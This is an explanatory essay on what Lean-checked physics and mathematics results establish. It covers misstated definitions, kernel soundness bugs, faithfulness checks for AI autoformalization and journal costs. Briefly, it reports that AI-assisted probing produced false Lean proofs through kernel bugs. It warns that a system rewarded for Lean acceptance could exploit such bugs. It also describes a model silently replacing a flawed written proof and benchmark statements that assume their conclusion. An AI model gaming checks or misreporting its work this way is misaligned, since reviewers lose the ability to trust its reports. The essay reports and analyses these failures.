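where λ is a classical function that never takes the values 0 or 1. The right-hand side equals 1 at u = Λ², becomes infinite at u = −Λ² and approaches 0 for large u, so τ can misbehave only where the physics says it should. If λ has the same value at τ and τ′, then τ′ = (aτ + b)/(cτ + d) for certain whole numbers a, b, c and d. Physically, this is a relabeling of charges. Any two couplings that satisfy the equation are therefore related by such a relabeling near each u. Lean takes the needed facts about λ as axioms and proves that the same relabeling works across a connected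 region.

The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used in earlier proofs. It does not list the physical hypotheses, which a reader has to find in the theorem's statement and the definitions it relies on. The statement and definitions are far shorter than the proof, so a physicist could review them without following every step.

A checker could catch a hidden assumption. Seiberg and Witten assumed that there are exactly two singular points. Douglas proved this for a class of algebraic curves and found that the postulates about massless particles alone allow 12n − 10 points, where n is a positive whole number (2, 14, 26 and so on). He has an explicit example with 14. H7, which describes how the theory responds to changes in Λ, excludes every number except 2. A checker would not accept a proof that there are exactly two points without H7 or a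 similar assumption.

Lean cannot tell whether a postulate is true, or even whether it excludes anything. An early version of H6 said that a function F, from which τ follows, consists of some known terms plus a series

c₁Λ⁴ + c₂Λ⁸ + …

whose coefficients may depend on a field variable a. But any F fits this description. One can subtract the known terms, divide the rest by Λ⁴, call the result c₁ and set the other coefficients to zero. Douglas noticed the problem by asking what stopped someone from choosing the coefficients after the fact. He added a scaling rule, under which doubling a must divide c₁ by four, and an arbitrary remainder won't obey it. Lean had accepted the empty version without complaint.

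He also checked the mathematics numerically, with 278 tests at 30 to 40 digits of precision. These were useful but not sufficient, since one set of proposed axioms passed 62 tests before an AI reviewer found three gaps in what they stated.

Some of the work is unfinished even for SU(2), including the construction of F and the verification of H3, which describes what happens when u circles a singular point. The SU(N) version is much less informative because its large axiom already includes the construction of a solution and the claim that the solution satisfies most of the postulates. A referee should check whether any assumption in a submitted paper contains most of the conclusion.

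### Which papers fit

Tooby-Smith considers a result suitable for a proof checker if it has a well-defined mathematical formulation, even when physicists cannot justify every assumption in it. Some kinds of paper already meet this test.

Algebraic classification is a good example. In *Physics as Code* (2026), Krippendorf and Tooby-Smith study SU(5) models, which combine three of the known forces into one. They define a charge spectrum, which records the charges of a model's fields, and prove how its properties change as it grows or shrinks. This lets them reduce a general claim to fewer cases. Physicists often scan such models with a program, but a scan cannot rule out exceptions among the models it skips.

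Quantum information is also suitable for formalization because many of its results are already theorems about matrices. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a proof of 126,367 lines with no added axioms. The theorem supports a result about what a questioner can verify by interrogating powerful but untrusted parties who share entangled particles. Even so, the project took 110 days. Douglas, Hoback, Mei and Nissim found that long algebraic calculations can also be surprisingly awkward to formalize, even when every step is rigorous.

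| Kind of paper | What Lean could check | What it would take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic classification | That no case is missing | That the class includes the models of interest |
| Quantum information | Bounds and limits for all states considered | That the states and operations describe a real device |
| Stability conditions | That a test works for every choice of parameters | The formula for the potential |
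| Numerical simulation | That the method converges, or has a bounded error | The physical model and any unverified code |
| Uncontrolled approximation | What follows if the approximation holds | That the error is small |
| Data analysis | The derivation of a statistical formula | The measurements and the choice of data |

Whole papers of the last three kinds are not yet suited to proof checking. For simulations, Krippendorf and colleagues cite a formal proof in Isabelle that Monte Carlo estimates, which use random samples, converge under stated conditions. The proof limits the chance of a large error but does not make any one estimate exact. To draw definite conclusions about a program from a theorem about an ideal algorithm, someone must also account for rounding and the details of the code.

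An uncontrolled approximation is one with no known bound on its error. Lean could confirm the algebra that follows it, but the physics usually depends on whether the approximation was good enough. In data analysis, most of the doubt concerns instruments, background signals and which events to keep. A formal proof of the statistical formula would not resolve these doubts, and could make the paper look more certain than it is. Krippendorf and colleagues warn of such false assurance in fields poorly suited to formalization, giving history as an example.

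Many papers contain more than one kind of argument. In the three-doublet study by Jurčiukonis and colleagues, Lean could check that every stable potential meets the conditions in their program. They measured their neural network's accuracy on sample potentials, so readers would have to judge it from the test data and how the authors chose that data.

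## What does a machine-checked physics result establish?

Suppose a physicist writes an argument in Lean and sends the code to a journal along with the paper. Before relying on the words "verified in Lean", a reader has four things to find out:

1. Did the kernel accept the proof?
2. Which axioms does the proof use?
3. Does the formal statement mean what the paper says?
4. Does the mathematics describe the physical system?

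Software can answer the first two questions almost unaided. The third needs someone who can read both the code and the paper, and the fourth needs a physicist. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn mathematicians in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (20 November 2026) that a Lean certificate "does not say that the statement means what you think it means".

### A true theorem with a wrong definition

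An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A student studies a particle on a line with the potential V(x) = −x², a hilltop that falls away forever on both sides. The energy has no lower limit, so the potential is unstable. The student writes:

```lean
def Stable (V : ℝ → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ x : ℝ, ∃ c : ℝ, c ≤ V x

theorem hilltop_stable : Stable (fun x => -x ^ 2) :=
  fun x => ⟨-x ^ 2, le_refl _⟩
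```

Lean accepts a definition that requires only that for every position x there is a number c no larger than V(x). Every potential satisfies it, since c can be V(x) itself. A correct definition would put "there is a c" first, as the Bath code does, so that the same c must work for every x.

The student has confused the same two claims that the 2006 paper confuses. Lean catches this confusion in a proof, because the step does not follow, but it can't catch it in a definition, which has no step to check. The theorem is true and its proof is valid, but the theorem has nothing to do with stability, and its name suggests the opposite of what happens physically.

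A physicist who reads the two-line definition carefully will notice the problem. The student can also find it by trying to prove that a potential known to be unstable, such as V(x) = −x², is not stable. The proof is impossible because the faulty definition makes every potential stable. Proving that V(x) = x² is stable would not reveal the problem, because that proof works under both the faulty definition and the correct one.

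### Can the kernel be wrong?

The logic behind Lean is unlikely to be the weak point. Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, offers mathematicians some reassurance about Lean's foundations in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the naive idea of a set by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Set theorists responded by restricting which sets exist. Lean instead uses type theory, where the expression for Russell's set is a syntax error.

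Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner shows how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's. A version of that type theory can also be translated into set theory with added axioms for some extremely large sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore produce a contradiction in the enlarged set theory, and few mathematicians expect one.

But a program can contain mistakes even if its logic is sound. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's code contained no `sorry`, the word Lean users write in place of a missing proof, and both the kernel and nanoda, an independent Lean proof checker, accepted it.

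The fault was in how the kernel handled certain data types. Lean users often define a type by rules for building its members, and the rules can be nested. For example, a tree may consist of a list of smaller trees. The kernel is supposed to check that every expression has the right type, such as a number where the rules require a number. It skipped this check for some parameters that play no real part in a nested type's definition. This made it possible to prove `False`, Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof. Any statement, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture, follows from `False`.

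According to the release note from Lean's developers, the second checker, nanoda, did not have the same bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar's proof exploited both. Someone had independently reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had only just come out. Two independent checkers are very unlikely to make the same mistake on a proof written in good faith, but they give less protection against a proof built to get past both.

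According to the developers' postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later. By then the repository had been public for three days.

Other bugs surfaced the same summer. The Lean (2026) release notes for 22 July describe an earlier kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run malicious code in the same process as the kernel, where simpler ways of cheating already existed. Unlike the Collatz bug, it did not get past comparator, the tool that the developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. According to the notes for a later Lean release, some of the bugs it fixed would also have got past comparator unless the user ran an external checker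 such as nanoda as well.

A fault outside the kernel can mislead a reader too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with blue check marks beside it. The security company traced the error to a function that cuts pieces out of text. An editor's check marks are therefore weaker evidence than a separate run of the kernel on the finished proof.

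These cases seem to have come from people probing Lean for weaknesses, mostly with AI, rather than from honest proofs that went wrong. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had such bugs too. The risk is very small for a proof that a person wrote in good faith, like the Bath one. It is larger for AI-generated code, because a system rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof could stumble on a bug and exploit it. In either case, anyone can recheck an old proof on the repaired kernel, which isn't possible with a referee's reading from 2006.

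Some critics consider the whole approach misguided. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which other people read it, criticize it and use it. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply this view to recent AI proofs and name three weaknesses: specification, regress and utility. Regress is the old worry that a program that checks proofs must itself be checked. The Collatz episode shows that the worry is legitimate, though a small kernel that many people attack and repair is a reasonable place to stop. Specification is the more serious problem, because a better kernel would not have helped the student with the hilltop.

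### Which axioms?

The command `#print axioms` answers the second question by listing the axioms a proof depends on. A typical proof that uses Mathlib depends on up to three standard axioms, one of which is the axiom of choice. If there is a `sorry` anywhere in the proof, the list also includes an axiom called `sorryAx`.

Physical hypotheses are not on the list, so a reader also needs the full statement. Lee (2026) writes in *(auto)formalization, but why* that a check establishes the formal statement "relative to the axioms and assumptions used".

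### Buzzard's tests

Kevin Buzzard published a guide to such claims on the Xena blog on 12 November 2026, prompted by OpenAI's October release of 722 papers. By then, the only papers retracted from the release were ones without Lean code. Buzzard thinks the code is important evidence that a paper is correct, but only after a reader has run some tests. Some readers might instead conclude that every paper with code must be correct, and others that the kernel bug makes a Lean check nearly worthless.

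He begins by asking whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. His example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers, ℕ, include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. The statement still compiles, because Lean only requires it to make sense, but no proof of it would compile.

A mathematician who knows Lean will see the problem at once, but some statements are far longer. When Buzzard wrote, a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacked. The company Axiom had announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions behind that statement are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code and cover the sporadic groups, the exceptions that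 belong to no regular family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it. This makes sense for a classification, because if the code defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. The same reasoning fails for the hilltop, where the wrong definition made the theorem easier to prove. A successful proof is good evidence for the definitions only when a mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false.

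Buzzard also looked at how much of each paper the code covers. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, the code for about 38 (13%) does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper.

Next, he asks whether the code compiles. When Anthropic invited him to examine its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

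For many of the October papers, nobody had yet run all of his tests. He had no reason to expect failures, but these papers were being described as "checked in Lean" before the checking was complete.

### Why the Bath counterexample needs the same reading

A counterexample needs only one definite case, but it is no safer than a proof if the theorem is misstated. A Lean user could take Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, set a, b and c to zero, and formally refute it. The kernel would be right to accept the refutation, but this would not disprove the actual theorem.

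A reader therefore has to check that the Bath code matches the 2006 paper. The formula for the potential must be the same, including factors such as the ½ in front of λ₁. `PotentialIsStable` must mean that one lower limit holds for all field values. The counterexample must also satisfy the same condition that the 2006 argument relies on. Suppose the code had left out the clause about J₂ and required only that J₄ never be negative. Then V = −|Φ₁|² − |Φ₂|² would have met the condition, since its J₄ is zero everywhere, and its energy has no lower limit. Lean would have accepted it as a counterexample, even though Maniatis and colleagues never claimed that this weaker condition guarantees stability.

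In this case, there is little doubt that the code matches the theorem. The definitions are short, and a physicist can check the counterexample by hand. The 2006 authors also corrected their theorem, which they would have been very unlikely to do if the code had misrepresented it. A refutation of a long paper with hundreds of definitions would need a much more careful comparison.

### Can software compare the meanings?

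AI systems could do some of this comparison, and researchers have begun to measure how well. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 460 items in which annotators matched phrases of the original text with parts of the formal statement. They also prepared 146 items without the surrounding context and assumptions, and some of these cannot be decided without that information. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognized only 28.2% of the undecidable items, which is worrying if editors want to use such a system to tell when they should ask the author.

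*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) instead compares what a formal statement implies, and what implies it, with what one would expect from the original text. This is a more systematic version of the test that would have exposed the hilltop definition. With the results to guide it, an AI translator produced 47% fewer translations that drifted from the original meaning. The method misses some drift caused by differing conventions, so the paper adds a separate structural test for such cases.

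A project from May 2026 shows how badly this can fail. A group at Meta used AI to formalize large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks, and Hales lists this among the year's milestones. Meta reported that its system had formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy, one of the Lean users whom Bastounis and colleagues quote, could not find a single formalized statement there without a fatal error. The group had checked for faithfulness mainly by asking other AI systems.

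### Why no program can guarantee a faithful translation

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that the difficulty is partly one of principle. In their main example, a textbook author gives an explicit family of polynomial equations p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0. The author defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that obviously (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

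The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if at least one n leaves the equation without a solution. The negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem means that no algorithm can decide in general whether a polynomial equation has a solution in natural numbers. That problem is about as hard as the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Deciding whether some n leaves the equation without a solution is harder still, and even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not always do it. A faithful translator would have to refuse the text whenever r does not exist, so no translator can get every case right. Bastounis and colleagues extend the argument to show that faithful translation can be arbitrarily hard in this sense.

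Lean does not detect the problem. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so there is no such N. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so N becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean confirms that 4 = 1 + 2 + 1.

The same problem can arise in simpler formulas. The period of a pendulum with small swings is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is its length and g the strength of gravity. Lean's library sets L/0 to 0, so Lean can prove that a pendulum without gravity has a period of zero, when in reality it wouldn't swing at all.

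No detailed reply to the argument seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out a program that translates every possible text correctly, but it doesn't show how often a good translator would fail on ordinary papers. Similarly, programmers routinely prove that particular programs halt, even though it has been known since the 1930s that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

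A translator can also add a hypothesis instead of guessing or giving up. In the textbook example, it could add "there is an n without a solution" to the theorem, and the author would then have to justify it. Bastounis and colleagues themselves say that a trustworthy system must sometimes output "I don't know".

The obstacle does not arise in this form for the 2006 paper, because its claims concern polynomials in real numbers, not natural numbers. Tarski's procedure can decide in principle whether a quantity defined by such formulas exists. The impossibility theorem is less relevant to physics than the practical evidence against relying on AI translation, such as the Meta textbooks and the low score on undecidable items.

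### Certifying the theorem or the written proof

Even when the formal statement is faithful to the paper's, the paper's proof may be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. At x = 0 the factorization gives −1, while the polynomial equals 1. The model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without noting the change, so Lean accepted the proof even though the written argument was wrong.

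In September, OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, along with a Lean version, that solutions to these equations can develop a singularity in finite time.

Bastounis and colleagues compared the written paper with the Lean code and found differences. One estimate in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the source term, while the Lean code uses m + 5. The Lean version of another estimate, for the effect of pressure, contains a quantity that is absent from the paper, because the code uses a different method to reach the bound.

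They rightly conclude that the Lean code does not certify the written proof. They accept that the code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim to have found an error in the paper. The extra derivative does not affect the final result, since the functions are smooth and the formal proof works with the weaker estimate. But a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative estimate elsewhere cannot cite the Lean code for it.

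A machine-checked proof can differ from the published one, and whether that matters depends on the kind of error. If the theorem is false, as in the 2006 paper, a sound kernel will reject every attempted proof. The generalized quantum Stein's lemma was true, but its 2010 proof had a gap. An AI system that could find its own proof might have certified the lemma without detecting the gap or identifying other results that used the same faulty method.

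A formalizer has to follow a written proof to check it. The mathematician Peter Scholze asked for such a check in December 2020 because he wanted to be sure of one of his proofs. Lean users completed the check, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in July 2022. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) tries to get AI systems to do the same for Euclid's *Elements* by splitting each written proof into segments, so that the formal version has to reflect the original reasoning. But Euclid's proofs are short and have an unusually clear structure.

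### From the mathematics to the physical system

Even when a formal theorem represents a physical theory correctly, it establishes a result about the theory's equations. According to the description of OpenAI's repository *NavierStokesAndEuler*, its Navier–Stokes code proves two of the alternatives in the official prize problem. In each, for every positive viscosity, there is a smooth initial flow and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution exists for all time. The result doesn't show that water in a tank will ever behave this way. Someone would have to apply the special force, and the equations assume a continuous, incompressible fluid. As the flow neared a singularity, its speed would approach the speed of sound, where a real fluid compresses noticeably and the equations no longer describe it well.

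With Yang–Mills theory, it was harder to tell whether the mathematics described the theory physicists had in mind. The blogger behind 4gravitons had expected the existence problem to be partly social, because the field was full of competing assumptions and objections to them. One person might believe the problem was solved while another found the same solution entirely unsatisfactory. Before OpenAI's proof became public, the blogger wrote that the important question was whether the mathematics "actually represents Yang-Mills theory", and that answering it takes expertise in physics.

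A theorem could easily be too weak to establish the intended result. For instance, "there is a field theory that satisfies these axioms" might be true because of the free field, which Douglas and his coauthors had already shown to satisfy one such set of axioms. The particles of a free field do not interact, so proving the statement would establish little about gluons. A useful theorem has to include properties that distinguish Yang–Mills theory from simpler theories.

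The committee had roughly this experience with the formal theorem that OpenAI first offered. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues say that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard part is determining whether "the theorem proved is the one announced". The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work that the construction relies on, which proof checkers do not test for.

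The committee kept the material private at first, which annoyed many mathematicians. On 5 November, Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the Lean version would come out first and the 1,147-page written proof later. The Lean version appeared on GitHub on 10 November with part of the material still missing, according to Lausson's *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (2026). Releasing the code first made some sense, since outside physicists could start with the definitions and the main statement and leave checking the proof to the kernel.

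Passing the committee's own, stronger tests is good evidence that the object in the code is what physicists mean by quantum Yang–Mills theory. It adds little to the evidence from decades of experiments and simulations that nature follows such a theory. 4gravitons reports seeing physicists shrug at the result for this reason, but thinks they may be too dismissive, because a working set of axioms could make other proofs possible.

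The proof that the committee checked also does not fully describe what happens in a collider, because it leaves out the quarks that gluons interact with there. OpenAI's broader claims include quarks, but the committee has not yet assessed that material, which it released together with the problems it already knew about.

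## Can AI do the translation fast enough to check ordinary papers?

AI can probably translate a paper fast enough if its theorem is precise and relies on mathematics already in Lean's libraries. During 2026, the time needed fell from weeks or months of expert labor to days of computing. But many physics papers don't meet those conditions. People also still have to check what the formal statements mean, which may now cost more than the computing.

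### The cost by hand

In 2005, proof assistant specialists Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate mathematics textbook took about a week. Cook (2026) quotes their article in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* and says the work was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. Tools and libraries have improved since 2005, but according to *PaperFormalizer*, a research paper can still take weeks to formalize by hand. The work also requires fluency in both the paper's subject and Lean, which few physicists have.

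Formal proofs are also much longer than ordinary ones. Mathematicians call the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor. A reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports factors of around 1,000 for some results about Turing machines, where the code must track several tapes.

The ratio depends heavily on what the library lacks, as four AI formalizations from 2026 show. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes how 30,000 agents worked for a week on a graduate textbook in combinatorics. Two larger projects come from the company Axiom Math. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* covers a huge online reference work for algebraic geometry, and *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) covers the classification of finite simple groups. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the fourth project.

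| Source text | Pages | Lines of Lean | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics textbook | over 500 | 130,000 | about 260 |
| Stacks Project | about 7,500 | 16 million | about 2,100 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 15,000 | 43.1 million | about 2,900 |
| Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 129 | 13 million | about 100,000 |

The ratio for Andrew Wiles's paper is so high because the paper cites deep theorems that nobody had formalized, and the Lean proof had to include them. Line by line, the paper is no more intricate than those behind the classification. A ten-page physics paper could also depend on hundreds of pages of earlier work. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes theoretical physics as "among the most depleted regions of the library".

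A formalizer can sometimes avoid a missing theorem. One exercise in a quantum computing textbook asks for a proof that every quantum channel E, a physical process that turns states into states, leaves some state unchanged. The book suggests a theorem of Schauder's, which Mathlib lacks. The solution behind *AxQM*, the quantum mechanics benchmark mentioned earlier, uses averages instead. Take any state ρ, apply E repeatedly, and average the first n results:

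ρₙ = (ρ + E(ρ) + … + Eⁿ⁻¹(ρ))/n

Because E is linear, E(ρₙ) − ρₙ = (Eⁿ(ρ) − ρ)/n, which goes to zero as n grows. The states of a finite-dimensional system form a closed and bounded set, so a subsequence of these averages converges, and E leaves its limit unchanged. This is easier than formalizing Schauder's theorem, but finding such a simpler proof takes mathematical skill, and there is rarely one for every gap in a paper.

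### Faster formalization in 2026

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved which arrangement of spheres is densest in eight dimensions. The sphere packing project began in 2024, when a team of mathematicians wrote a blueprint, a detailed plan that splits her proof into small steps, and started translating the proof. According to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026), the AI system Gauss finished the eight-dimensional case in five days. That time doesn't include about two years of human preparation. The 24-dimensional case took two weeks and came to over 200,000 lines, well above the figure Scientific American gave.

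Anthropic's agents needed far less preparation for Fermat's Last Theorem. They worked from 7 to 17 August 2026, and the finished proof uses 29,511 theorems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote only the one-line goal statement and occasionally commented on priorities. But the agents drew on human work, including a published exposition of Wiles's argument, Mathlib, and 106 files adapted from two earlier projects.

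Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps a graph of which theorem statements depend on which. Agents used the graph to decide what to prove next. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false ones early. The agents' time estimates were far too long. On the morning of the fifth day, they still expected the rest of a major theorem to take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening.

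According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard, whose own project had the same goal, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalization can now do. Number theorists had long trusted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The Navier–Stokes proof is closer to what a journal would face because it was new. OpenAI says that its agents found it on 5 September, about 88 hours after they started, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it. A journal would have a harder task, because a referee normally has only the paper, while OpenAI's own system had just produced the argument.

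Smaller budgets can also be enough. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Liehr and colleagues report in their guide that they had to set up special workflows and tools when they began formalizing their own papers in February and March 2026. By November, a basic set of prompts was enough for any paper under 150 pages that relied only on its own arguments and Mathlib.

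### A textbook of quantum mechanics

Few of these cases involved physics. The largest attempt in physics appeared on 1 December 2026. *Autonomous formalisation of finite-dimensional quantum mechanics grounded in axiomatic foundations* (Koppens, 2026) presents a system that formalized most of *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*, the standard textbook by Michael Nielsen and Isaac Chuang. The system starts with the book's text, a mathematical library and the postulates of quantum mechanics. AI agents plan the work, then write, review and repair the Lean code. They coordinate through knowledge graphs, networks of linked items that change as the work proceeds, much as the Fermat agents coordinated through Prove2Me.

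The postulates sit in a layer of their own, which keeps the physics apart from the mathematics. In the textbook they are roughly as follows:

- The state of an isolated system is a vector ψ of length 1 in a complex vector space.
- Over time, the state changes by a unitary operator, a linear map that preserves lengths.
- A measurement is a set of operators Mₘ, one for each outcome m, for which the sum of all Mₘ†Mₘ is the identity. Outcome m has probability ⟨ψ|Mₘ†Mₘ|ψ⟩.
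- The state space of a combined system is the tensor product of the state spaces of its parts.

The probabilities of all outcomes add up to ⟨ψ|ψ⟩, which is 1. Lean's kernel can check this algebra, but it can't check whether a real detector clicks with those probabilities. In Koppens's library, Lean keeps physical assumptions separate from the results proved from them, so a reader can trace a result back to the assumptions it needs.

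Without such discipline, an AI system can put the conclusion into the hypotheses. *AxQM* gives an example from another benchmark's task on phase estimation, a quantum algorithm. The formal statement assumes what the algorithm's circuit does to certain states instead of building the circuit, and the rest follows in a line or two. A postulate layer makes such shortcuts easier to spot.

The system formalized 505 of the 509 items within its scope, with no human intervention in the content of any item. The scope excluded part of the book. *AxQM*, which Koppens and three colleagues had published in September, appears to draw on the same library, since it also reports 505 formalized items. It counts 687 items in the book, so about 73% were formalized. The rest included essay questions, graphs to plot, intuitive arguments, numerical work and anything involving infinitely many dimensions. Excluding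 infinite dimensions matters for physics, because even the position of a single particle on a line needs an infinite-dimensional space.

Koppens also reports 24 corrected errors in the book, about one for every 21 formalized items. That is a striking number for a textbook that generations of students have worked through, though the total does not separate misprints from false theorems.

The same system also built on the textbook's library to formalize three research papers and 28 landmark theorems. The papers are better evidence for journals than the textbook is, because journals have to check research papers, but three papers in one well-prepared field are a small sample.

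AI agents, not people, reviewed the items as the system produced them. For the September benchmark, one of the four authors compared formal statements with the textbook, and three other people helped to check them. *AxQM* also offers indirect evidence that its shared definitions are correct. For the median item, 84% of the definitions and results it depends on also support at least one other item, and over a hundred items use each of the Pauli matrices, which describe basic operations on a quantum bit. A serious mistake in such a widely used definition would probably have surfaced, but a mistake in a single exercise might not have. The authors ask outside physicists to look for errors, which seems wise, especially as all four have ties to Axiomatic AI, a company that Koppens co-founded.

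### Research papers

AI systems have formalized other research in quantum physics. *MerLean* (2026) formalized three selected papers on quantum computing. It also translates the Lean code back into ordinary language, so that a physicist who can't read Lean can compare it with the original paper. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), Lu, Tjoa and Cirac had agents formalize the fundamental theorem of matrix-product states. These states describe a chain of quantum particles by multiplying matrices, and the theorem specifies when two sets of matrices describe the same state. The agents worked from a blueprint, with periodic human review, and found proofs of some statements that are not in the standard literature.

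*Paper2Lean* (2026) takes a paper as a PDF and divides the translation of each statement among three workers. One writes the Lean version, another compares its meaning with the original, and a third repairs any mismatch. The system then freezes the statement before it looks for a proof, so an agent that gets stuck cannot replace the theorem with an easier one. It can reopen a statement only if it finds a gap in the statement or its assumptions. The released collection covers 20 papers in 110,910 lines, about 5,500 per paper, and people corrected it by hand before its release.

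Formal Papers, the Google DeepMind catalog, shows each paper's statements beside their Lean versions and lists the axioms they use. A notice on the site calls the collection experimental and warns that the match between informal and formal statements requires "human verification". The warning also covers the wording of the major theorems that the papers cite.

People also make mistakes when they check translations. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated theorems from 50 papers by hand and reviewed the results. Language models then searched for mistakes and found real ones in 11 of the 50 translations. In seven other cases, the theorem was false as published because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. Combining people and AI is probably the best way to check translations at present. Proving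 the corrected statements was a separate task. By 2 October 2026, the best system had proved 40 of them, and no system had proved the other ten.

### A rough cost for one journal

The Fermat run used about six billion output tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces. In a Hacker News thread started by jlebar (2026), a commenter estimated that these would cost $300,000 at public prices. That is about $10 per theorem, or 2.3 cents per line of AI-written Lean. The estimate excludes the text that the agents read and the earlier attempts that failed. For comparison, Buzzard's own grant was £1 million over five years.

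Suppose a physics journal receives 1,000 submissions a year and tries to formalize the main results of those that contain a suitable theorem. The middle estimate below uses the average length from *Paper2Lean* and nearly triples the Fermat price to allow for reading and failed attempts. The high estimate assumes that a typical paper needs a lot of missing library material. The number of suitable papers and the hours of checking are guesses.

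| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers attempted | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Lines of Lean per paper | 2,000 | 5,500 | 50,000 |
| Computing cost per line | $0.02 | $0.06 | $0.20 |
| Computing cost per paper | $40 | $330 | $10,000 |
| Expert checking per paper | 3 hours | 10 hours | 40 hours |
| Checking cost per paper, at $100 an hour | $300 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| **Total per year** | **$34,000** | **$266,000** | **$5.6 million** |

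The totals differ by a factor of more than 150, so they are only good for rough comparisons. If formalizing a paper by hand took four weeks, 200 papers would cost $3.2 million and keep about 17 experts busy full time. The middle estimate is about a twelfth of that, and three-quarters of the middle estimate pays for people to read statements, which cheaper computing would not reduce. The 2,000 hours of reading equal about one full-time job, but no one person could do it because the papers would come from many specialties.

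*MerLean* reports 11,891 articles in the quantum physics section of the preprint server arXiv in 2025. At the middle estimate that one paper in five is suitable, checking them would cost about $3.2 million. The true share is probably higher in this field because so many of its results are theorems about matrices.

False results could cost more to check. The price per line comes from a run that ended in a proof, but agents working on a false lemma may use far more tokens before they find a counterexample or give up. A journal would therefore have to limit what it spends on each paper.

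### Submissions nobody has selected

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a trial on unselected physics submissions. The textbook, the research papers and the famous theorems were all chosen, usually because they looked suitable.

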